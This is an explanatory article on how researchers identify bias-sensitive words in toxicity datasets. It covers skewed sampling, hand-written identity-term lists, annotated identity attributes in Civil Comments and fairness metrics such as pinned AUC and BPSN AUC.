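# How bias-sensitive words are identified in toxicity datasets

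## What makes a word bias-sensitive in a toxicity dataset

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive. Websites use these classifiers to hide comments or queue them for a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. The classifier learns from a toxicity dataset, a collection of comments that people have labelled toxic or not. It often also learns to treat some harmless words, such as "gay" or "muslim", as signs of abuse. A word is bias-sensitive when its presence changes a classifier's estimate more than its meaning justifies. Anyone who wants to measure or reduce this problem first has to decide which words to watch.

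On 15 August 2018, Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave the sentence "that arab killed the plants" a hate score of 0.87 out of 1. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) lists it with other neutral sentences that scored high, including "those guys are nerds" (0.83) and "can you throw that garbage please" (0.74). To find such errors, the researchers ran 400,000 single words through the service and built sentences around words that scored high, so the examples show that the errors happened but not how often. The examples also don't quite prove that one word caused each high score, because no sentence is paired with a version that lacks the word. A classifier the researchers trained themselves gives clearer evidence, since it scored "kat is a woman" at 0.63,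 which counts as hateful, and "alice is a woman" at 0.23.

A Perspective score from 2018 cannot be compared with a later one, because Jigsaw retrained the model several times. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) complain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw did so without publishing version numbers. They cite a re-scoring of one well-known set of prompts in which a later version labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. The service still runs in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day.

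The fault persisted after that version. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that words like "gay" and "jews" still caused harmless texts to be flagged. In a hand-sorted sample of wrongly flagged texts, neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's errors, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. Platforms are now turning to language models for moderation, and these have a related problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems from the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed for friendly use. None of the systems reliably agreed with annotators from those communities.

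### How a dataset comes to link harmless words with abuse

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), describes building a classifier as a series of steps. A sampler takes a set of keywords, which may be empty, and returns posts from a website. Annotators label each post following written guidelines. Software turns the text into numbers, and a model learns to predict the label from them.

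Bias usually starts with sampling, because abuse is rare. Estimates for Twitter range from 0.1% to 3% of tweets, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 10 to 300 abusive ones. Dataset makers therefore look for ways to raise that share. Some take a random sample and add posts that are more likely to be abusive, such as those by users whom moderators have blocked for personal attacks. Others skip the random sample and search for words or topics that tend to attract abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six widely used datasets and found that none used purely random sampling.

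Wiegand and colleagues' main example is a dataset of some 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter with 17 query words, and the search happened to return a great many tweets, many of them sexist, about whether women should commentate on football. As a result, "football", "sport" and "announcer" occur almost exclusively in tweets labelled abusive. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the dataset's words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than expected by chance. The top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, built from an enriched random sample, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

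A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets labeled 70% of 500 new tweets mentioning football or sport as abusive. Researchers who read the tweets judged that at most 5% were. This kind of failure is usually measured by the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic texts that a classifier wrongly labels toxic, which is roughly 70% here.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because the test tweets would have come from the same skewed collection. On such a test, the classifier had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed abuse and false alarms, of 80.5 out of 100. Deleting 25 topic words from the data lowered the score to 74.7, so some of the classifier's apparent skill had come from recognizing tweets about football. Even the query words were associated with a label, "WomenAgainstFeminism" with abuse and "gamergate" with its absence. *Directions in Abusive Language Training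 Data* (2020) adds that most researchers do not know how common their keywords are in ordinary use, so they cannot tell how far they have skewed their own data.

Keyword search is not the whole story, though. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked at Jigsaw with 127,820 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia, a collection of the enriched random kind. The word "gay" still appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same share held throughout, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

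0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A classifier that labels every comment containing "gay" as toxic would be right more often than wrong on this data, but it would also flag "I am a gay man", as early versions of Jigsaw's model did. The word is linked to toxicity because people use it when writing abuse, not because comments were sampled for it, and the dataset had too few harmless uses to correct the link.

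A single author can also skew a dataset. In the Waseem and Hovy data, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so that person's favorite topics look like signs of racism. Garg and colleagues also report a later experiment that applied both sampling methods to one large collection, in which the source of the text mattered more than the method. Keyword search is the best-documented cause of the skew, but a dataset built without it can still be skewed.

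The resulting fault in the classifier is called lexical bias. The classifier labels a text toxic because it contains a certain word, regardless of what the text says. Much of the research on lexical bias concerns identity terms, which are words or phrases that name a social group, such as "muslim", "gay" or "deaf". Words that are not identity terms, such as "football" and "nerd", can also be bias-sensitive. Researchers also define "identity term" differently. Dixon and colleagues use it for neutral names of groups, whereas Garg and colleagues introduce it as a negative phrase for a group's members and give an anti-Jewish slur as their example.

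### Two definitions that can disagree

Badjatiya and colleagues call a word bias-sensitive if a classifier is "unreasonably biased" with respect to it "to a very high degree". In one of their examples, a classifier gives the one-word text "muslims" a 0.81 probability of being hateful. In another, it gives "Is Alex acting weird because she is a woman?" a much higher score than the same question about a man, which makes "she" and "woman" bias-sensitive. Under this definition, whether a word is bias-sensitive depends on the classifier as well as the word, so retraining the classifier can make a word stop being bias-sensitive.

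The word "unreasonably" matters in this definition because some associations between a word and a label are reasonable. The paper's example is the sentence "Pakistan is a country with beautiful mountains". A program that looks for place names should associate "Pakistan" with the label "location", but a hate speech classifier should not associate it with "hateful". Slurs do carry information about abuse, so the paper suggests using a dictionary of abusive words to keep them off the list.

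Garg and colleagues define bias-sensitive words as the terms that contribute to lexical bias, which arises when certain terms appear disproportionately often in content labelled toxic. Strictly read, this definition still requires a classifier that makes errors. But they treat lexical bias chiefly as a fault of the collected data, and hold that researchers can assess it in the dataset as well as in the model. A researcher who applies the definition to the dataset alone can find bias-sensitive words by counting, before training a classifier.

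The word "donkey" meets the frequency criterion for bias sensitivity, but it does not seem to bias the classifier "to a very high degree". Badjatiya and colleagues found it in more hateful than neutral Wikipedia comments, a striking excess when fewer than one comment in ten is toxic. Yet their uncorrected classifier scored "he hit the donkey" at 0.289, well within the neutral range. The score fell to 0.021 after they corrected for the words on their lists, so "donkey" had probably raised it, but not enough to change the classification. This evidence is thin because it comes from one sentence.

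Something similar happened to a whole list. The same researchers took the roughly fifty identity terms that Dixon's team had written down and fed each one, alone, to a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. For a list T, one of their bias scores works out as the average amount by which the probability of "hateful" exceeds one half:

(1/|T|) × Σ max(p(hateful | w) − 0.5, 0), summed over the words w in T

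The identity terms scored 0.0144, while two lists that the researchers had extracted automatically, using skewed counts and single-word predictions, scored 0.0666 and 0.0505. The researchers concluded that the classifier was not biased towards the identity terms. Judging by the matching totals, these were the same comments in which Dixon and colleagues had found "gay" six times as common among toxic comments as overall.

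The average is not enough to support that conclusion. An average of 0.0144 over fifty words is a total excess of 0.72, so as many as seven words could score 0.6, or two could score above 0.8. The uncorrected classifier gave "he is a gay" a score of 0.786. This classifier may well have shown little bias on most of the hand-written list and strong bias on a few words.

The definitions can also disagree when a word's counts are balanced but the classifier is still biased. Most classifiers since about 2019 start from a language model pre-trained on a large amount of general text, and fine-tuning on the toxicity dataset only adjusts it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that simple changes to how often words and labels occur together in the fine-tuning data are ineffective when the model has been pre-trained. A researcher could balance the counts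 for "muslim", remove it from the list of bias-sensitive words, and still have a classifier whose predictions are biased by it.

Which definition people use often depends on what they have access to. Outsiders cannot see the training data of a commercial service, so they can only test its behaviour. Someone publishing a new dataset has no classifier yet and can only count words. Where both are possible, the classifier's behaviour is the better guide to harm, because the classifier is what hides people's comments. The counts help explain where that behaviour came from.

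### Why the choice of words matters

Researchers tend to use one list for two jobs: it decides which words they correct, and then which words they test. Dixon and colleagues wrote down 51 identity terms and checked how each was distributed in their data. For those with the worst imbalance they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles. To see whether this had helped, they built 77,000 artificial sentences by slotting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___", and calculated a false positive rate for each term. One of their summary measures is

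Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over the terms t in T

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences and FPRₜ the rate on those containing term t. A classifier that treats every term alike scores zero. "Football" is not in T, so it adds nothing to the sum, however many harmless tweets about football the classifier would flag. The correction did work on its own terms. Template performance rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on a scale where 1 means that every toxic sentence outranks every harmless one, and performance on ordinary comments barely moved. It is a result about the words on the list.

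The overlap can make the evaluation circular. In one of their corrections, Badjatiya and colleagues replaced each listed word with a dummy tag, which words of the same part of speech can share. They then measured how far the classifier's scores for the listed words spread around their average, and for the identity terms the spread fell to 0.0000. They attributed this to the list being mostly nouns, which meant that the classifier received practically the same input for every term and could hardly have scored them differently. This zero is therefore not evidence that the classifier handles harmless comments about these groups any better.

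Garg and colleagues also warn of "bias shift". Replacing "black" with the more general "color", for example, may transfer the association with abuse to the new word, and a test built from a fixed list will not detect this. Nobody measures the false positives caused by a word missing from the list, and if a real insult is listed by mistake, someone may hide it from the classifier, which needs it to detect toxicity.

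The survey describes four ways to build a list of bias-sensitive words. Researchers can write the list by hand, as Dixon's team did. They can work from comments that annotators have marked for the identities they mention, which shifts the focus from single words to whole comments. They can score every word in the dataset by its local mutual information with the toxic label. This measure is related to the one behind the football ranking but gives more weight to frequent words. Finally, they can use an algorithm to select words based on skewed counts or a classifier's predictions. A newer option, which the survey does not cover, is to ask a language model to propose the terms.

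## Identity-term lists written by hand

The most direct way to choose bias-sensitive words is to list them by hand. After Dixon and colleagues traced their classifier's errors to the skewed use of "gay", they listed common identity terms and looked for a similar skew in the others. For each term, they compared the percentage of toxic comments that contain it with the percentage of all comments that do. The table shows ten of the thirteen terms they reported, and the last column is the first percentage divided by the second.

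| Term | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

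Dixon and colleagues used this comparison to decide which terms needed extra harmless text, but they give no cut-off for that decision and don't name the terms that met it. Badjatiya and colleagues later described the list itself as the outcome of the comparison, a selection of terms that appear disproportionately in hateful comments. The figures don't support that description, because "heterosexual" and "bisexual" were rarer in toxic comments than in the whole collection, and both stayed in the set that Dixon's team used for testing.

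Choosing terms by hand helped here because counting words would probably have revealed little about "bisexual". If the training comments were toxic about as often as the test comments, the 0.01% of toxic comments containing the word amounts to roughly one comment. Yet the uncorrected classifier appears to have its second-highest false positive rate on "bisexual", after "queer", judging by the order of terms in the chart. The classifier may have treated "bisexual" like the more common words for sexual orientation.

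Later papers disagree about whether the list had 50 or 51 terms because the original paper is inconsistent. Its text gives 51, but its charts show 50. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by much the same team, also uses 50. The researchers probably wrote down 51 terms and tested 50. The two sets probably differ by more than one word, since "atheist", "feminist" and "islam" are in the table of frequencies but not in the charts. The 50 terms cover sexual orientation, gender, religion, ethnicity, nationality and age, plus three words for disabilities ("blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed"). They include terms for majority groups, such as "straight", "white" and "christian".

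### Testing and correcting with the list

Dixon's template test inserts identity terms into sentence templates, and the choice of term should not change a sentence's label. For example, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all ___" is toxic, whichever term fills the slot. Half of the 77,000 sentences were toxic, and every term appeared equally often.

When the team added harmless Wikipedia passages to correct the classifier, they took text length into account, because toxic comments tend to be short and their model, a convolutional neural network, was sensitive to length. They sorted the comments into length ranges. Within each range, they added enough harmless passages containing a term to lower the toxic share of texts with that term to the share in the whole dataset. Without this step, a classifier could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long encyclopedia passages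 but still flagged it in short comments. The team assumed that the passages were non-toxic, and when they checked 1,000 by labelling them, 99.5% were.

Adding harmless text might improve any classifier, so the team also trained a control version with the same number of randomly chosen article passages. They trained each version ten times, then summed the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The correction reduced this sum from 74.1 to 52.9, while the control scored 77.7. With 50 terms and rates between 0 and 1, one classifier's sum cannot exceed 50, so these totals presumably cover all ten runs. If so, the average term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the correction and 11 points after it. The same sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7, although the team had added only harmless text.

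False positive rates depend on the cut-off score above which a website acts, and websites choose different cut-offs or sort comments by score instead. Dixon and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that needs no cut-off. The usual one is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. But AUC can hide bias if researchers calculate it separately for each term. In a simulated example, a classifier inflates the scores of all comments containing "short", whether toxic or harmless. It still usually ranks toxic comments above harmless ones within that group, so its AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall". When the two groups are pooled, the AUC falls to 0.79, which shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the word responsible.

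Their solution, pinned AUC, compares each term with a common background. For a term t, a researcher samples texts containing t and mixes them with an equally large sample from the full test set D:

pDₜ = s(Dₜ) + s(D), where |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|

pAUCₜ = AUC(pDₜ)

In the simulation, "short" now scores 0.79 and "tall" 0.84. The pinned AUC equality difference adds up how far the terms lie from the AUC on the full set:

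Σ |AUC − pAUCₜ|, summed over the terms t in T

Dixon and colleagues reported a fall from 6.37 to 4.07 after the correction, against 6.84 for the control.

A year later, Borkan and colleagues showed that pinned AUC can change even if the classifier stays the same. A mixed sample contains four kinds of pairs of a toxic and a harmless text, since each text can come from the term's group or from the background. Pinned AUC is the average of the AUCs for these four kinds, weighted by the number of pairs in each. False positives show up in the pairs that combine a harmless text containing the term with a toxic text from the background. These make up a quarter of all pairs if half the texts in each group are toxic, but a smaller share if few of the texts containing the term are harmless.

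The team tested this on the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier by randomly deleting half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set. Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggested less bias even though the classifier had not changed. The deletion left the "gay" sentences two-thirds toxic and cut the share of pairs that reveal the bias from 25% to about 17%. The 2018 results still hold because the original templates were balanced between toxic and harmless sentences. On real comments, however, pinned AUC understates bias most for words that appear mostly in abuse, which are the words it was meant to catch. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), from the same group, replaces it with metrics that report the different comparisons separately instead of averaging them.

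### Picking group names from a classifier's weights

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) combines a model's ranking of words with selection by hand, though Garg and colleagues also class its list as handwritten. Kennedy and colleagues first trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives every word a weight, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. From the words weighted most strongly toward hate, they then picked 25 that identify groups. They don't report how far down the ranking they went.

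A machine clearly helped choose the words. The list has both the singular and plural of "jew", "muslim" and "black", but only the singular "gay" and the plural "africans". It also has "allah", "race", "religion" and "democat", presumably a misspelling of "democrat". Only nine of the 25 words exactly match one of Dixon's 50 terms. For a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the researchers kept the ten words that were also strong predictors there, which did not include "white".

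With the list in hand, they fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, and found that it too relied heavily on group names. It labelled as hateful a *New York Times* sentence saying that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". To measure how much a word contributes, they blank it out and record how far the score for hate drops. They repeat this with different neighbouring words, which a language model supplies, and take the average:

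φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s(x) is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". Training then minimises

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)², summed over the listed words w in the text

where L′ is the ordinary training error and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the average runs over many contexts, the penalty discourages the classifier from reacting to "muslim" in itself but leaves it free to react to "muslim" in combination with an insult.

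The researchers compared this with deleting the listed words. They measured false positives on *New York Times* articles rather than on posts from either site, using 12,500 articles containing the 25 words, or 5,000 containing the ten. They assumed that no article was hateful except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. Another team later reran the experiments with the original code (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021, *Reproducibility Report*).

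| Training data | Correction | False positives, Kennedy and colleagues | False positives, Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | none | 22.2% | 29.5% |
| Gab | words deleted | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Gab | penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Gab | penalty, α = 1 | 9.9% | not reported |
| Stormfront | none | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Stormfront | words deleted | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Stormfront | penalty, α = 1 | 4.6% | 9.1% |

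On Gab, the stronger penalty and deletion both more than halved the false positives. But deletion reduced the share of hateful posts caught by the classifier from 67% to 60%, while with the penalty it caught 69%. This is the best evidence that a classifier needs group names to recognise some hate speech and should not just ignore them. The Stormfront result is much weaker, because the rates varied by several points between training runs in the original experiment, and the penalty slightly increased false positives in the rerun.

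The word rankings from the same study show gaps in the list. Before the penalty, the fourth most important word for the Gab-trained BERT model was "mosques", which the researchers had not listed. The top twenty also included "nitrous" and "niro", which no one would think to put on a list of identity terms. BERT breaks rare words into pieces, and these two may share an opening piece with a racial slur.

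Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, applied the same 25 words to comments from Twitter and Wikipedia, although the list reflects which words predicted hate on Gab. They argue, much as Kennedy does, that identity terms help to detect abuse, so a classifier should weigh them together with another feature of the comment. They used the comment's subjectivity and raised F1 by up to 1.9 points over Kennedy's penalty.

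### What a hand-written list leaves out

Many identity terms have other meanings. A search for "old" finds old articles as well as old people, and "straight" and "blind" are similarly ambiguous. Dixon and colleagues named "white vs black" as a problem for future work. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from YouTube chess channels, where "black" and "white" usually refer to the two sides in a game. The classifiers flagged only 1.25% and 0.43% of the comments, but when the researchers read 1,000 flagged comments, 82.4% were harmless. These errors can't all be attributed to "black" and "white", since the comments were also full of words like "attack" and "threat". Still, a researcher who counted every "black" in these comments as a mention of Black people would greatly overcount such mentions.

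Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, built a large list of identity terms at Google and tested it on online comments in which annotators had marked the groups mentioned. Plain word matching identified the type of group with an F1 of about 91 out of 100, and a trained recogniser reached 92. Filters for excluding other meanings of the terms did worse than plain matching because they also removed genuine mentions. Plain matching may therefore be good enough for ordinary discussion, even though some terms are ambiguous.

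People don't fully agree on what counts as an identity term. When Klu and Sethi asked annotators to mark such words in 337 comments, agreement was about 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Highlighting candidate words raised it to 0.76, though some annotators may have deferred to the highlights.

A more serious problem is that a list can leave out a whole group, which can hide bias against it. Kennedy's list has no words for disability, and Dixon's three include none for mental illness. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44. "I am a person with mental illness", which none of these lists would cover, received the highest of these scores,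 0.62.

Those examples are single sentences, so the researchers also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with 56 phrases for disabled people. They had used guidelines from three American organisations to sort the phrases into recommended and discouraged. Recommended phrases, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the toxicity score by only 0.007 on average, though the effect was stronger for some types of disability. Discouraged phrases, such as "a slow learner", raised it by 0.057. The training data may explain part of the increase. In a large set of labelled comments, 21% of those mentioning mental illness were toxic, against 8% overall, and the words that distinguished them included "homeless", "guns" and "drugs". *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) reports a similar negative bias in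 other toxicity tools.

Lists also miss variants of the words they contain. Dixon's 50 terms include "jewish" but not "jews", which was the sixth most important word for Kennedy's Gab classifier. Phrases such as "a person with mental illness" are even harder to catch with a list, because no single word in them names the group. Klu and Sethi started with about 1,400 basic English terms. Language specialists and software then added nearly 14,000 related forms, including plurals, common misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". But the list covers only ethnicity and nationality, religion, and gender and sexuality, so terms such as "deaf", which is on Dixon's list, fall outside its scope.

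### Why researchers still write lists

Badjatiya and colleagues object that hand-curated lists don't generalise or scale, and the gaps described above support their objection. But anyone can check a short list, which is a great advantage. A reader without training in statistics can go through fifty words, notice that mental illness is missing and point this out. Writing the list also takes little effort and doesn't require a trained classifier or labelled comments.

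A hand-written list can also start from the groups that a law or a website's rules protect. Badjatiya and colleagues' definition of hate speech names race, religion, ethnic and national origin, sex, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity. A list's author can make sure that each category has some words, including words for groups that the dataset hardly mentions. Members of these groups can also help choose the words. Meta AI built its list from terms that people use to describe themselves, not only common dictionary terms, and invited the public to suggest more. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022), also from Meta, lists nearly 600 terms across 13 demographic categories.

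Recent benchmarks still rely on fixed lists, and some are very short. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a toxicity dataset of 6,822 posts, covers eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. It again omits disabled people. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), which tests language models for "us versus them" bias rather than toxicity, uses 165 identity terms in four sentence structures. The list goes well beyond the usual protected groups, with entries such as "single parents", "police critics" and "NATO supporters".

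Testing even a few groups can reveal bias in a current system. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) tested language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases built largely from templates. It compared errors for each target group with errors for six others in otherwise identical sentences. The bias was clearer in missed hate than in false alarms. The model Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

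## Comments annotated for the identities they mention

A word list finds a mention of a group only when the mention contains a listed word. People reading the whole comment can also recognise mentions that use other words, so some dataset makers ask annotators which groups each comment mentions. The answers become identity attributes, which are labels on the whole comment.

The main dataset of this kind is Civil Comments, named after a commenting plugin for independent news sites. The comments appeared on about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The company behind the plugin released them as an open archive when it shut down. Jigsaw then had crowdworkers label about two million comments for toxicity and 448,000 of those for the identities they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias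 with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Daniel Borkan, Lucas Dixon and three colleagues, introduced the labelled data. Jigsaw had until then measured bias with template sentences. Three of its engineers wrote that these "do not capture any of the complexity and variety of real comments", in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

Jigsaw chose some of the 448,000 comments using models trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling, so that annotators would often see comments that mention a group. Because the sample is not random, the share of comments marked "Muslim" does not measure how often people on news sites discuss Muslims. The selection may also have favoured obvious mentions, because comments that the earlier models missed were less likely to reach an annotator.

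### From annotators' answers to a label

Annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list, and they could choose several options. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 24 attributes in the released data:

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual, other |
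| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

The value of an attribute is the fraction of annotators who chose it. Suppose ten people annotate an invented comment, "Same-sex marriage has been legal here for years and the sky hasn't fallen." Eight choose "homosexual", three of those eight also choose "bisexual", and two choose nothing. The comment gets 0.8 for "homosexual", 0.3 for "bisexual" and 0 for every other attribute. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.5 counts it as a mention of gay people but not of bisexual people. Matching the comment against Dixon's 50 terms would have found nothing. Conversely, a word list would match "black" in "Black ice on the bridge again this morning", but the "Black" attribute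 is 0 if all ten annotators see no reference to race.

Annotators also rate each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", and the toxicity score is the fraction who chose one of the first two. Most users count a comment as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. Ties matter because a handful of annotators can produce only a few possible scores. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports ten annotators per comment and over a hundred for some, but the sample record on the dataset card had only four. With four annotators, a two-two split gives exactly 0.5. Some researchers include comments with that score, while others, including Klu and Sethi, keep only labels above 0.5.

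Annotators saw each comment without the one it replied to. If someone writes "they should be allowed to build one too" under a comment about a mosque, an annotator can't know that "they" are Muslims.

### Measuring errors for each group

The Jigsaw team published the data together with new measures of bias, three of them based on AUC, which shows how reliably a classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. For any group, the comments fall into four sets. G⁻ and G⁺ are the harmless and toxic comments that mention the group, while B⁻ and B⁺ are the harmless and toxic comments that don't, which the team calls the background. Each measure compares one harmless set with one toxic set:

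Subgroup AUC = AUC(G⁻, G⁺)

BPSN AUC = AUC(G⁻, B⁺)

BNSP AUC = AUC(B⁻, G⁺)

A low subgroup AUC means the classifier has trouble telling harmless from toxic comments about the group. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments about the group tend to score above toxic comments about other things, which suggests false positives. Suppose a harmless comment about gay parents scores 0.7 and a toxic comment about a hockey coach scores 0.6. At any cut-off between the two, a website would hide the first comment and publish the second. BNSP AUC is low in the reverse case, when toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments about other things, so the classifier misses abuse. Borkan and colleagues recommend these measures in place of pinned AUC.

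The team first tried the measures on the old template sentences, scored by versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had trained version 6 with extra harmless text, using Dixon's method.

| Term | Version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 1 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| homosexual | 6 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| gay | 1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| gay | 6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
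| straight | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| straight | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first version separated harmless from toxic sentences about homosexual people almost perfectly, but more often than not it scored those harmless sentences above toxic sentences about other groups. This error shows up only in BPSN AUC. For "straight", the first version had the opposite problem and was slightly prone to missing abuse.

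All three measures ignore a shift in scores that is too small to put comments in the wrong order. The team therefore added the average equality gap, which compares harmless comments with harmless comments (or toxic with toxic):

gap = 0.5 − P(a background comment scores higher than a comment about the group)

If the classifier treats the group like everyone else, a harmless sentence about the group outscores a harmless background sentence half the time, and the gap is zero. For harmless sentences with "bisexual", the gap grew from 0.35 to 0.41 between the two versions, although BPSN AUC improved from 0.97 to 0.99. In the later version, these sentences outscored harmless background sentences about 91% of the time, which would matter to a website that sorts comments by score.

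Both versions showed more bias on the annotated comments than on the templates, and their results were lowest for groups that people often attack online, such as Black, gay and Jewish people. The sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text, but hardly better on comments of all lengths. Even among short comments, results did not improve for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. Dixon's team had found "black" barely more common in toxic comments than overall, which probably explains why Jigsaw left it out. The attributes therefore revealed a bias that the counts for a single word had not predicted. However, the labels on real comments are noisier than those on templates, and some apparent false positives may be comments that annotators rated wrongly.

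### Training a classifier to predict the attributes

A developer can also use identity attributes in training without choosing any words. In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) trained one network to predict both a comment's toxicity and nine of its identity attributes. They reasoned that a network trained to predict separately whether a comment mentions gay people, for example, is less likely to classify the comment as toxic because of that mention.

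Their network reads the comment forwards and backwards, gives more weight to some words than to others, and passes the result through shared layers to ten outputs. Training minimises

L = Σ β [α J(toxicity) + (1 − α) Σ J(identity)], summed over the comments

where J is the prediction error on one label, the inner sum covers the nine attributes, and α = 0.6 balances the two tasks. The weight β is 1 for most comments but 3 for harmless comments that mention a group, so false positives on those cost the network three times as much.

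Vaidya and colleagues had identity annotations for only 405,130 of their 1,804,874 comments, so they trained another classifier on those comments and used its predictions as identity labels for the other 1.4 million.

To summarise bias in one number, they used a generalised mean of the nine subgroup AUCs:

M = ((1/N) Σ mₛᵖ)^(1/p), with p = −5

The negative power pulls the result towards the worst group's score. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70, the ordinary mean is 0.92 but M is 0.89. The multi-task model reached 0.9407, against 0.9325 for the best of the ordinary networks. For gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people, subgroup AUC rose by 3–5% and BPSN AUC by about 5–7%. F1 for toxicity rose from 0.66 to 0.71, so detection improved as bias fell.

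A second multi-task model, which predicted five types of toxicity such as threats and insults instead of identities, scored only 0.9317, so training on several tasks was not enough by itself. But much of the gain may have come from giving triple weight to harmless comments about groups, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of that weighting. Vaidya and colleagues also acknowledge that the identity-predicting model adapts poorly to new identities.

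Their counts show how sensitive such data are to processing. They report that 19% of comments marked "homosexual" were toxic, whereas the Jigsaw team reports 28% for almost the same number of comments. One possible cause is that the two analyses treated toxicity scores of exactly 0.5 differently. Both rates are far above the 8% for all comments.

### From marked comments to a word list

An attribute does not record which words led annotators to choose it. Anyone who wants to mask words or put them in templates still has to derive a list, and the simplest way is to count. For the attribute "homosexual", a researcher divides the annotated comments into those that reach the threshold and the rest, then calculates for each word w:

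ratio = (share of comments with the attribute that contain w) / (share of other comments that contain w)

In an invented example, "marriage" occurs in 2,200 of 11,000 comments marked "homosexual" (20%) and in 3,940 of 394,000 others (1%), so the ratio is 20. Rare words can get a huge ratio by chance, so the researcher also needs a minimum count.

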